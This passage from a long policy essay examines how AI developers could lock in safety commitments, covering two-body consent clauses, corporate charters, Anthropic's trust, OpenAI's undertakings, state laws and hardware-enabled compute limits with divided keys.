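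A notice period helps only if the commitment stays in force until the period ends. The framework meets this condition, because the review body keeps all its powers during the 30 days. But a funding round or a product launch can easily last longer than 30 days. A company could borrow the Greek approach and require two board votes a year apart, with an election of directors in between.

Under a ratchet, one body can tighten a commitment alone, but loosening it requires a second body's consent. A board might be free to raise the share of compute for safety research from 10% to 12%, but need outside consent to lower it again. Somebody has to decide which direction counts as tighter. Ecuador's constitution had a ratchet of this kind: only a constituent assembly could approve an amendment that restricted rights. In 2014 its Constitutional Court reasoned that abolishing presidential term limits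 expanded the rights of voters and candidates, so the easiest amendment procedure was enough. Three years later, a new president who wanted to restore the limits faced a credible threat that the court would call this a restriction of rights. He got a referendum on restoring them only by scheduling it before the court could rule, which Dixon and Landau call "a questionable maneuver".

A company could reverse a ratchet in the same way. It might raise the safety share to 15% while widening the definition of safety research to include product testing, and call the package a tightening. The second body should therefore decide whether each change is a tightening or a loosening. A ratchet can also discourage increases, because a board that can't go back from 12% may never try it. The drafter can solve this by allowing temporary increases that expire on a fixed date without anyone's consent.

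The clause also has to cover indirect ways of weakening the promise. In New York, a city needs the legislature's approval to sell a park or to change how it uses one. Turner's framework covers more of these indirect routes, including restrictions on the review body's access, seats on it left empty for more than 30 days, and reorganisations that take AI work out of its reach. It ends with a catch-all for any pattern of action that impairs the body's work. Dixon and Landau recommend this mixture of specific rules and a general standard. They cite Hungary, where the ruling party defended each of its constitutional changes by pointing to a similar law in another democracy, although together the changes made the party very hard to vote out. A company could likewise give its safety team slightly older chips, make its queue slightly longer and slightly widen the list of approved projects, and defend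 each change as minor.

The drafter must also say what happens if the second body does not answer. Under the framework, a contract goes ahead if the review body raises no objection within ten business days, which it can extend by ten more. That may suit routine sales, but for a reversal, silence should count as refusal. Otherwise, the company could get its reversal by leaving the second body too short of staff to reply. Under New York's rule, for example, a city cannot sell a park if its bill never comes to a vote. Treating silence as refusal would block every reversal if the second body ceased to exist, so the clause should name a successor, much as Maine lets its attorney general step in for a defunct easement holder.

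Finally, the consent requirement must also apply to changes to the clause that creates it. Otherwise the board can delete the requirement by an ordinary vote and then cancel the promise by another. To prevent this, South Africa's constitution puts its amendment rule among the provisions that are hardest to amend. ConstitutionNet's *Variation of amendment procedures within one constitution* notes that some unamendable clauses expressly cover themselves for the same reason. The clause should also protect the second body's existence, membership and budget, which Turner's framework does not adequately protect.

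### When a protected rule becomes unpopular

Even a well-drafted clause can keep a commitment in place long after most people stop wanting it. Gilbert (2017) argues in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* that rules that are hard to change can end up both unpopular and unstable. In his example, the tax rate is 1% and three legislators would prefer 2%, 10% and 20%. By majority vote they could move to 10%. If all three must agree, the first legislator will accept only a rate closer to 2% than the present 1%, so the new rate has to stay below 3%. Suppose they settle on 2% and a year later want 3%, 11% and 21%. They can make another small change, and then another the year after, so the rate keeps changing while two of the three legislators remain dissatisfied.

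Gilbert's real-world example also involves two bodies, since amending the Texas constitution takes a supermajority of the legislature and a majority of voters. Texans amended it in 2007 to allow a tax exemption for the homes of some disabled veterans, and extended the exemption in 2011, 2013 and 2015. Gilbert also looked at 37 ballots on which two competing proposals would have changed the same law by different amounts. The smaller change got more votes on 24 of them (65%). This is suggestive evidence that hard-to-change rules collapse, but it directly shows only that smaller changes attract more support.

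A compute commitment could follow the same pattern. Suppose a company has promised 10% of its compute to safety research, its board now wants 2%, and the second body thinks 9% would be enough. The second body will accept any figure above 8%, so the board gets a cut to just over 8% and asks for another the next year. After several rounds, outsiders will have little reason to trust the current figure. Still, a commitment that shrinks by a percentage point or two a year protects far more research than one the board can cancel immediately.

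Gilbert's argument applies when preferences keep moving in one direction. This could realistically happen here, because the reserved chips may become more valuable to the company every year. If the pressure is towards more safety research instead, a ratchet avoids the problem, because the board can raise the share by itself.

Less frequent votes would also help. Suppose Gilbert's three legislators could not vote for five years, and each one's preferred rate rose by a point a year, to 7%, 15% and 25%. The first legislator would accept anything below 13%, so the rate could jump from 1% to nearly 13%. With a vote every year, it would have reached only about 7%. The drawback is that the legislators would spend five years at a rate that nobody wanted. A compute commitment could have a full review every three to five years. Between reviews, a single body could decide the technical details, such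 as how to convert one type of chip into another, and an emergency exit could deal with anything that cannot wait.

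## Binding a company through trusts, charters, contracts and law

A rule that two bodies must agree before a company drops a promise is only as strong as the document that contains it. Managers can delete a rule from a web page, but if they break one in a contract, the other party can sue. The table ranks seven instruments, roughly from weakest to strongest, for a company incorporated in Delaware, as Anthropic and OpenAI are.

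| Instrument | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Managers or the board | Regulators and investors, if it misled people | A fine or damages for deception |
| Board resolution | A majority of directors | The board itself | Orders to managers, or their dismissal |
| Charter clause | The board and a majority of the voting stock, or more if the charter requires it | Stockholders | A court order stopping the breach |
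| Separate trust or foundation | Whoever its founding documents name | The enforcers those documents name, and the attorney general if it is a charity | An order to the trustees, or their removal |
| Contract with an outsider | Both parties together | The outsider | Usually money, sometimes an order to perform |
| Forfeitable stake | The company and whoever would receive the stake | Whoever would receive it | Payment, unless a court considers it a penalty |
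| Statute | The legislature | Usually an attorney general or regulator | Fines, sometimes an injunction |

### What each instrument adds

A published policy has some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, and investors can sue over false statements that affected the price of their shares. Both have to show that the company misled someone, so a company runs a real legal risk if it secretly ignores its policy, but probably not if it openly announces a change. A board resolution binds managers but adds little, because the directors can rescind it at their next meeting.

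A charter is harder to change, because in Delaware the board must propose an amendment and a majority of the voting stock must approve it. The charter can demand more, such as 80% of the votes or the consent of a special class of stock. Under Delaware's corporation statute, stockholders can remove a requirement for a larger vote only by that same larger vote. Any such requirement has to cover mergers too, because otherwise the company could merge into a new one whose charter leaves out the promise.

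Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. The people affected can't sue over that balance, but stockholders can if together they hold at least 2% of the stock or, in a listed company, stock worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that price, a 2% holding would cost about $22 billion, but stockholders need only $2 million in stock to sue, or about 24,000 shares. Worried investors could realistically raise $2 million, but they would probably still lose, because courts rarely second-guess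 directors who took care and had no conflict of interest, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out.

Under a contract, a party that has suffered a loss can sue. A university that loses promised computing time can show a court the cost of renting it elsewhere. But if a company breaks a promise to a university not to release a model too early, the harm falls on the public, and the university may have no loss to prove. The contract should therefore state that money would be an inadequate remedy and that the university may seek a court order enforcing the promise. Delaware courts often respect such clauses, though a judge may hesitate to supervise a company's computing for years. The two parties can also agree to cancel the contract, so a company that wants its promise to hold should make it to several outsiders, as Schelling suggested for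 the house buyer's bet.

A forfeitable stake deals with losses that nobody can prove, because the parties fix the sum in advance. However, American courts enforce an agreed sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss. If a developer promised to pay a university $5 billion for withdrawing $50 million of computing, a judge would probably consider the sum a penalty and refuse to enforce it. To reduce this risk, the developer could hand the money to an independent trust at the start and earn it back in yearly instalments by keeping its promise. A breach would then stop the repayments, so nobody would have to collect a fine. A court could still treat this arrangement as a penalty, and no developer has tested it.

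### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's board must consult the trustees of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing its safety policy, and those trustees also elect most of the board. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the trust as outside lawyers, describe its design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust's stated purpose is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and it has no individual beneficiaries. It holds Class T stock, which carries almost no claim on profits but lets the five trustees elect directors. At first they could elect one of five directors, and the number was to rise to three. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who choose their own successors.

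*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors, a majority, since February 2026. However, Zinner's diagram of the votes shows that one of the four seats requires additional approval. If someone else can refuse the trust's candidate for that seat, the trust can fill only three seats on its own.

The trustees have no direct power over managers. They can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and would have to elect directors willing to do it. They receive advance notice of certain major decisions and can ask for information, which the company may withhold for some reasons, such as customer confidentiality. Trustees serve one-year terms that their fellow trustees can renew without limit. They must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint anyone, and The Standard's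 *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. But management has no vote on whether a trustee stays, so the trustees are more independent than the review body in Turner's proposal to Google, whose members the chief scientist could remove.

Their position also depends on who can change the trust's powers. In 2023 Morley and colleagues described three ways to change them. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust could elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also act without the trustees, which the lawyers call a failsafe for investors. The required supermajority was to grow over time, as the technology became more powerful.

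The lawyers did not give the figure. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier charter, quotes a threshold of 85% of the general voting power, or a combination of votes from the founders and two groups of investors. Its author was not sure that this was the rule the lawyers had described, because that rule might have been in the separate trust agreement. That agreement was not public when the *Harvard Law Review* chapter appeared in 2025.

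The listing then changed who could override the trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes a new Class F share held by a company that the seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Critics had worried that Amazon and Google might vote to abolish the trust. Zinner puts their holdings at 14.6% and 13.4%, but both hold a class of stock with no vote on general matters.

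Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. So the trust is well protected against an outside investor who wants faster growth, but less so against founders who change their minds and can bring their staff with them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which votes only on certain limited matters. The seven founders would at least have to agree among themselves. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and that if they can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the votes of ordinary stockholders.

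The founders' control can also end. If the number of founders at Anthropic stays below three for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founder and employee shares lapse, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust would keep its right to elect directors and would no longer face a founder majority on general matters, so its power should increase as the people who designed it leave.

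An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The 2026 filings partly address this by setting out the voting rights in detail, but they can't show how the trustees would behave in a conflict. The trustees are not publicly known to have removed a director or stopped a release, and they don't publish their advice.

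It is also unclear who would act if the trustees were too lenient. Morley and colleagues say the company can enforce the trust, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. *Amoral Drift* objects that stockholders might sue trustees who harmed the company, but presumably wouldn't sue trustees who let it do something unsafe and profitable.

More importantly for commitments about compute, the trust chooses directors but doesn't protect any particular promise. The directors can decide that a promise is no longer useful, as Anthropic's board did in February 2026 with the pledge to pause. To protect a reserved share of its compute, Anthropic would need a charter clause requiring the trust's consent before anyone reduced the share or changed the clause.

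### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a charity, which gave influence over its reorganisation to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. In late 2024 OpenAI planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in which the non-profit would hold a stake. Former employees and others objected that the non-profit would lose control. After talks with both attorneys general, the company announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control.

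OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group, and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation also holds special stock that lets it appoint and remove the company's directors regardless of the size of its stake, so OpenAI can sell more shares without weakening the foundation's control.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement that she did not object, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Both relied on several undertakings. When the company's directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits. The foundation's safety and security committee can require extra safeguards and stop the release of a model. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about significant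 changes to its governance.

On paper, this is stronger than Anthropic's trust in two ways. The committee has power over releases, whereas Anthropic's trustees can only choose directors. And a public official can take OpenAI to court without owning stock or suffering a loss. But an attorney general who receives notice of a change still has to decide to fight it, and a later one may have other priorities. The undertakings also don't reserve any computing for safety research, so they would not have protected the fifth that OpenAI promised its superalignment team.

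Their main weakness is that the two boards are not independent of each other, and a second vote by the same people adds very little protection. When the restructuring took effect, all the foundation's directors except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI committed to having, within a year, at least two foundation directors who were not on the company's board.

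OpenAI had not listed its shares by November 2026. It may do so as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). It would then have to publish its charter, which would show investors exactly how the foundation's control could end.

### Pressure from employees and suppliers

*Amoral Drift* argues that structures like these will fail even if nobody amends them. The title comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who studied why public companies abandon social goals. In their account, a bidder offers to buy the company at a premium and run it in a more profitable but harmful way. Each small stockholder may dislike the harm but knows her shares will almost certainly not decide the outcome. Suppose she would give up $10,000 to prevent the harm if the choice were hers alone, and her shares have a one in 100,000 chance of being decisive.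 Refusing to sell is then worth ten cents to her, so almost any premium will persuade her to sell. Directors who foresee this run the company that way themselves before a bidder can.

Hart and Zingales suggest protecting the board from stockholders, which Anthropic and OpenAI did. But *Amoral Drift* argues that the greater danger to AI companies comes from "superstakeholders", the people and firms that a company can't do without and that stand to share in its profits. These are mainly skilled employees and the large technology companies that supply computing. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board used its undisputed legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing. The board reinstated Altman within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left.

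Anthropic's dependence on its suppliers has grown since the chapter appeared. Zinner lists seven technology companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's stock alongside the public offering. Five of them already sell it chips or computing capacity. The shares carry no general voting rights, but the companies' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner adds that the existence of these rights isn't evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

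The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments to purchases and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and Zinner reports that it expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Together these would cover about 28% of the commitments, and the rest must come from future revenue or new financing. If Anthropic stopped selling its best models for a year, its suppliers would still expect payment and could sue. By the ranking above, its promises to suppliers are much stronger than any promise it has made to slow down.

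The chapter's argument is persuasive about general missions, but employees don't always push towards profit. Google's staff pushed the company to rule out AI weapons in 2018. OpenAI's board gave the public very little explanation in 2023, and it might have kept more of the staff's support by pointing to a specific broken promise. The chapter itself cites research on European companies owned by foundations, which tend to be reasonably profitable and can preserve a mission when the foundation's directors stay separate from the company's managers. It doubts that Anthropic's trustees will develop the necessary loyalty in one-year terms, although they can renew those terms indefinitely.

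A better safeguard is to take the decision away from the people under pressure. Staff who threaten to resign can make a board rehire its chief executive, but they have much less leverage over an independent charity that already owns a set of chips and whose trustees would break the law by giving the chips back. Amoral drift is therefore a reason to transfer assets early rather than rely on the future judgement of a sympathetic board.

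### Can a company bind itself not to race?

Some promises can't take the form of an asset. For example, a company might try to guarantee that it will never own the world's most capable model by arranging to destroy itself if it ever does. There is a good case that this arrangement would not be legally enforceable.

A company's board and stockholders can amend its charter. Even if the charter forbids amendment, a judge may be reluctant to stop owners who all agree to change it. Delaware law partly addresses this by protecting charter provisions that require a larger vote, so a company can give a veto to an outsider who holds a special class of stock. But the outsider can later change their mind, and the directors of a non-profit owner can decide not to enforce the company's promise.

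A company could avoid relying on anyone's later judgement by arranging for its model weights to be deleted and its chips disabled automatically as soon as it took the lead. A government that regarded the company as important to the economy or to national security would probably intervene. Lenders would object to losing the property that secured their loans, and stockholders could accuse the directors of deliberately destroying the value of their shares. The stockholders' objection is the easiest to meet, because a company can warn investors before they buy. Anthropic's filing said that its structure could lead to decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, and the public still bought more than $80 billion of shares. However, those investors accepted a risk of lower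 profits, which is a much smaller concession than agreeing to the company's destruction.

Handing over control is more promising than destroying anything. A company could issue 90% of its stock to a trusted outsider, with no votes attached unless the company starts to race. A court would probably respect this, because the outsider would have owned the stock all along. But the outsider would then own most of an enormously valuable company and have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to conclude that the race was justified. He could also make a deal with the board before the votes took effect. One remedy might be to issue stock like Anthropic's Class T, which carries power over the board but no share of the profits. The company could also divide such stock among several institutions.

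All these devices need a clear trigger that never goes off by accident. "The world's most capable model" is a poor one, because it depends on disputed tests and on models that rivals haven't released. A limit on the operations used in a single training run is much easier to measure, but a company could stay below it and still take the lead with better methods.

These objections make it unlikely that a leading developer could legally guarantee never to race, particularly against its government's wishes. They are weaker against narrower promises, such as a contract to supply chip-hours to universities, which destroys nothing, has a measurable trigger and gives nobody the chance to make a fortune by ignoring a breach.

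### Insolvency, lenders and sales

A narrow promise can still fail when the company runs out of money. Under American bankruptcy law, an insolvent company can reject a contract that both sides still have to perform. The other party can then claim damages, but it has to share whatever money is left with the company's other creditors. If replacing the promised computing would cost a university $50 million, and the company pays its ordinary creditors 20 cents on the dollar, the university loses its access and receives $10 million.

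When a company goes bankrupt, lenders with a claim on particular property are paid first from the sale of that property. If the company's chips sell for $8 billion and it has borrowed $10 billion against them, those lenders take all the proceeds. A bankruptcy court can also sell the chips free of most other claims, so the buyer need not honour the company's promises about how to use them.

The company can avoid some of this by giving the chips away while it is financially healthy, with its lenders' written consent. It has to act early, because a court can undo a gift that the company made while insolvent, or that left it insolvent, and may look back two years or more. A clause that hands over the chips when the company files for bankruptcy would usually be unenforceable, but one triggered by a broken promise has a better chance if the company breaks the promise before it files.

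Insolvency also limits how much any penalty can deter. A company can't lose more than it has, so once it expects to fail, a $50 billion fine deters it no more than a $5 billion one. The same limit applies after a disaster. International Business Times, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure. A stake already paid to an independent trustee avoids this problem because the money leaves the company before the trouble starts.

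A solvent company can escape its commitments by selling only its chips and models, because the buyer usually doesn't take on the seller's promises. Contracts normally continue if the buyer takes over the whole company, by purchase or merger. A buyer may need only to hire the staff and license the models. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the staff of Inflection, an AI developer organised as a public benefit corporation, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection kept its charter and its public commitments, but the people who had been building its models now worked at Microsoft. Little was lost because Microsoft had signed the same White House commitments as Inflection, but another buyer might not have made any.

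To prevent this, the drafter can forbid the company from transferring its chips, its models or most of its research staff unless the recipient accepts the same promise in writing. Tesla attached a similar condition to its patents. The outsider who holds the promise should also be able to claim the stake as soon as an unapproved transfer happens, because a lawsuit against what remains of the company may be worthless.

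### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

A statute still binds a company after it changes owners, and its managers can't repeal it. The main duties in California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, including how it secures unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally.

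The company must also comply with the framework it publishes, which turns a voluntary policy into a legal duty. If the framework requires a test before release and the company skips it, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also prohibits materially false statements about compliance. It protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which makes it more likely that someone outside the company will hear of a breach.

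SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's consent and can apply the change immediately. The law also lets the company choose its own thresholds, so even its first framework can be undemanding. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so promises in that policy did not automatically become duties under the law.

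The wording of a framework can be disputed, just as a contract's can. In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model with high hacking ability but without the safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. Only the attorney general can sue over such a dispute under SB 53, so a watchdog that believes it has found a breach can only complain.

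New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. Large developers must publish and follow a framework, and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Like California, New York does not forbid developers from weakening their frameworks. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

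These amounts are small for the largest companies. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Even if a fine were certain, a single one would not deter a company that stood to gain $2 billion from releasing a model early. Damage to its reputation and the prospect of stricter laws probably matter more.

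A state legislature could require companies to get a regulator's approval before weakening their frameworks, or to give six months' notice. A later legislature could still repeal the law, and Congress could override such laws in every state at once.

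## Locks in hardware and divided control of keys

Some engineers want to rely less on legislatures and courts by building commitments into the hardware, so that the chips will not run a forbidden job even if a new board or owner of the company wants them to. A hardware-enabled guarantee is a mechanism that enforces a rule on how a chip is used and can prove to others that it does so.

The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) proposed a hardware lock whose rules people could change without replacing the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea in more detail for ARIA, a British government research agency. David Dalrymple, who co-wrote the 2025 report, originally imagined chips that enforced an agreed set of rules on their own, so that nobody needed to know who owned them or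 where they were. He and his colleagues concluded that this would require almost flawless hardware and software, and they now expect early versions to need physical inspections and a register of owners.

### The parts around the chip

In a FlexHEG device, a sealed enclosure contains the AI chip, its memory and a second, smaller computer called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions to and from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can record or block them. The guarantee processor also has a clock and a private key, a secret number it uses to sign statements. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a statement came from that device.

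If sensors in the enclosure detect an attempt to open it, the device erases its secret keys and can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The sensors work separately from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger this destruction remotely. The designs and code would be public, because a company has little reason to trust a lock that its rival designed in private.

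The enclosure's required strength depends on the promise. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows inspectors when it has been opened, is enough to support claims about what a chip has already done. A promise about the future needs stronger protection because the owner might not care about getting caught, so the chip has to stop working before anyone can bypass the rules.

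Outside engineers could probably start most easily by adding the guarantee processor to the network card, which connects an AI chip to the rest of the cluster. The card already handles the traffic between machines, and a data centre can replace it with another manufacturer's. Building the processor into the AI chip would be more secure but would take the chip's designer years.

### Loading a rule and checking a job

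The rules reach the device as firmware, the low-level software that controls hardware. The guarantee processor stores a list of people or institutions who may approve changes, and it installs an update only if enough of them sign it. A company might need five signatures out of seven to change a limit on training, but only three to adjust a technical setting within an agreed range. An update can also change the list of signatories or the number required. As with a two-body rule, such an update must be at least as hard to approve as any other.

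To enforce a limit on training, the devices have to count operations across thousands of chips. Each guarantee processor attaches a receipt to the results it passes on, recording how much computing went into them and which chips did it. Adding up running totals would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends the result back. If A adds B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000. Petrie and Aarne's design avoids this by keeping a separate tally for each chip, which gives the correct total of 3,000. They estimate that a list of tallies for a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

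The count also has to cover data from outside the cluster, because producing it may have taken a lot of computing. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring an auditor to vouch for such data, or preventing the chips from using it for some months.

The guarantee processor can check the receipts by repeating a random sample of the calculations. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which is enough to double-check one of the chip's 192 processing units. If a training run is about to exceed the limit, the guarantee processor blocks the next step.

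The devices can then combine their receipts into a signed certificate stating, for example, that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The certificate need not reveal the exact number, the data or the design of the model. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof can also prove a statement without revealing anything else. But *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) says such proofs still take too much computing for most AI uses.

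Proving that a company has not trained a forbidden model takes more evidence. Petrie and colleagues propose that the company produce receipts for everything its chips did, including the hours they were idle, until the receipts account for the data centre's whole capacity. These receipts would not show what chips in another building were doing.

### Binding commitments

Petrie and colleagues describe a "binding commitment", in which an owner chooses a set of rules and applies it to its own devices for a fixed period. Until the period ends, neither the owner nor its staff can remove the rules, and the devices can prove to other parties that the rules are in force. An owner can precommit in this way without a regulator imposing the rules.

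Suppose two companies, North and South, each promise not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations. On 1 January 2027, each applies the limit to all its chips for 24 months. Each also promises to renew the limit by 1 July 2028, six months before it expires, for 24 months from the date of renewal. If both renew on 1 July 2028, their limits run until 1 July 2030, and the next renewal is due by 1 January 2030.

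Now suppose South does not renew. On 1 July 2028 its chips still report an expiry date of 1 January 2029, so North knows South will be free to exceed the limit in six months. South can't do so any earlier on those chips. North can use that time to negotiate, alert regulators or customers, and prepare to let its own limit lapse on the same day. If the companies had agreed to renew only on the expiry date, North would have had no warning.

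This works only if North has not already renewed. If North renews on 1 July and South then declines, North must keep to the limit until July 2030, while South is free of it from January 2029. North would be at a disadvantage for those 18 months, so each company has a reason to wait for the other to renew first. A rule that renews one company's commitment only if the other renews would solve this, but Petrie and colleagues think it would be difficult to build into the devices. They suggest the companies take turns, renewing the commitment on some of their chips at a time. If North and South each renew on a tenth of their chips per round and finish by 1 July, the share of chips North has renewed is never more than a tenth ahead of South's.

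The chips enforce the limit but not South's promise to renew it. South has the ordinary reasons to keep that promise, such as its reputation and the risk that North will drop its limit too. South may also decline to renew in good faith, for example because it has found a fault in the rule, so the companies should agree in advance how to propose a corrected version.

The length of the term determines how long a mistake can last. If a company renews a T-month term w months before it expires, it renews every T − w months and always has between w and T months left. In this example, the term is 24 months and the company renews six months before expiry, so it renews every 18 months, and a mistake discovered just after renewal lasts almost 24. A 12-month term with the same six months' warning would halve that, but companies would have to renew every six months, giving them three times as many opportunities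 to abandon the commitment.

A company could also bind itself to reserve chips by setting, say, a tenth of them to accept only jobs that a group of universities has signed. This would prevent managers from moving product work onto those chips, but it couldn't make the company keep them running. Hardware locks therefore work much better for promises not to do something than for promises to provide something, which still need a contract.

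### Licences and meters

The table compares binding commitments with three other mechanisms. They differ most in what happens if nobody takes any action.

| Mechanism | What it does | What happens if nobody acts | Who can release the company early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | Blocks certain uses for a fixed period | The rule expires and the owner is free | Nobody, unless the rules allow it |
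| Expiring licence | Lets a chip run only while it has a valid permit | The chip stops or works only in a limited way | Whoever issues the permit |
| Metering | Proves how the owner used the chips | The reports stop, which outsiders can notice | The company can stop reporting whenever it likes |
| Divided key | Keeps a file unreadable | The file stays unreadable | Enough of the key holders |

A chip with an expiring licence needs a new signed permit every few months. The issuer can deliver it by any route, including on a disk, so the chip needs no internet connection. Each permit can require the latest version of the rules. If permits last three months, an owner can put off a new rule for up to three months. Permits that expire sooner bring in new rules faster but make more work for the owner.

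Licences can put heavy pressure on a company that breaks a promise. Suppose a company owes a tenth of its computing to a group of universities, and the universities issue the licences its other chips need to run. If the company stops providing the computing, the universities can stop issuing licences without having to sue. If there are 90,000 of these other chips, each earning $2 an hour, the company would lose about $4.3 million a day once the licences ran out.

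The universities could also try to get more than the company had promised them by threatening to withhold permits. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses the same danger between states. In its basic design, every approver must sign a change to the rules, but a majority can extend the existing ones, so a single approver can't shut the chips down by refusing to sign. Another safeguard is a baseline set of rules that applies when a chip's permit expires. These rules might still let the chip run small jobs or approved models, which would limit the damage from a dispute.

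Metering uses the same receipts as the training limit but doesn't block anything. Suppose a company with 10,000 chips has promised a tenth of its computing to safety research. In a month of 730 hours, it has 7.3 million chip-hours available. The receipts show 700,000 chip-hours for safety researchers, 6.2 million for products and 400,000 idle, which add up to 7.3 million, so no hours are missing. The safety researchers got 9.6% of the available hours, which is less than the company promised, but 10.1% of the hours used. The contract should specify whether the promised tenth is a share of available hours or of used hours.

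A meter also can't detect what a job is for. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip can't distinguish a search for security flaws by someone who means to repair them from one by someone who means to exploit them. It can't distinguish safety research from product testing either. The contract could instead count jobs that named researchers have signed with their own keys, because a device can check those signatures. People would still have to judge whether those researchers do useful safety work.

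*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls on-chip metering "the most technically ambitious monitoring proposal". It compares several designs, one of which places many small counters across the chip's surface. That system can survive losing one counter, but no single barrier protects them all. FlexHEG puts the checking in one guarantee processor, which is easier to protect but becomes a single point of failure.

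### Dividing a key

A company that promises to keep a file closed, such as the weights of a dangerous model, can encrypt the file and divide the decryption key among five institutions so that any three can open it together but no two can. Adi Shamir published a standard method for dividing a key this way in 1979. It relies on the fact that three points determine a curve of the form a + bx + cx², while infinitely many such curves pass through two points.

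Suppose that the secret key is the number 11. The company picks two more numbers at random, here 3 and 2, and uses the formula

f(x) = 11 + 3x + 2x²,

keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. Holder 1 gets f(1) = 16, and holders 2 to 5 get 8, 4, 4 and 8. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key by calculating 3 × 16 − 3 × 8 + 4 = 28, which leaves a remainder of 11. Holders 1 and 2 alone learn nothing, because for each of the 17 possible keys there is exactly one curve that fits their two numbers. Real keys are far too large to guess, but the arithmetic is the same.

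The number of holders who must agree affects both how easily they can open the file and how likely everyone is to lose access to it. The table assumes that each holder has a 20% chance of agreeing to open the file and a 10% chance of losing its share, and that the holders act independently.

| Who must agree | Chance that enough would agree | Chance of losing the key for good |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder with the whole key | 20% | 10% |
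| Three of five | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.03% | 41% |

Requiring three of five key holders to agree makes both an unwanted release and a permanent lockout less likely than relying on a single holder. Requiring all five makes an unwanted release very unlikely, but one careless institution can then lock everyone out permanently. As with two-body rules, these figures are too optimistic if the holders depend on the same funder or respond to the same pressure.

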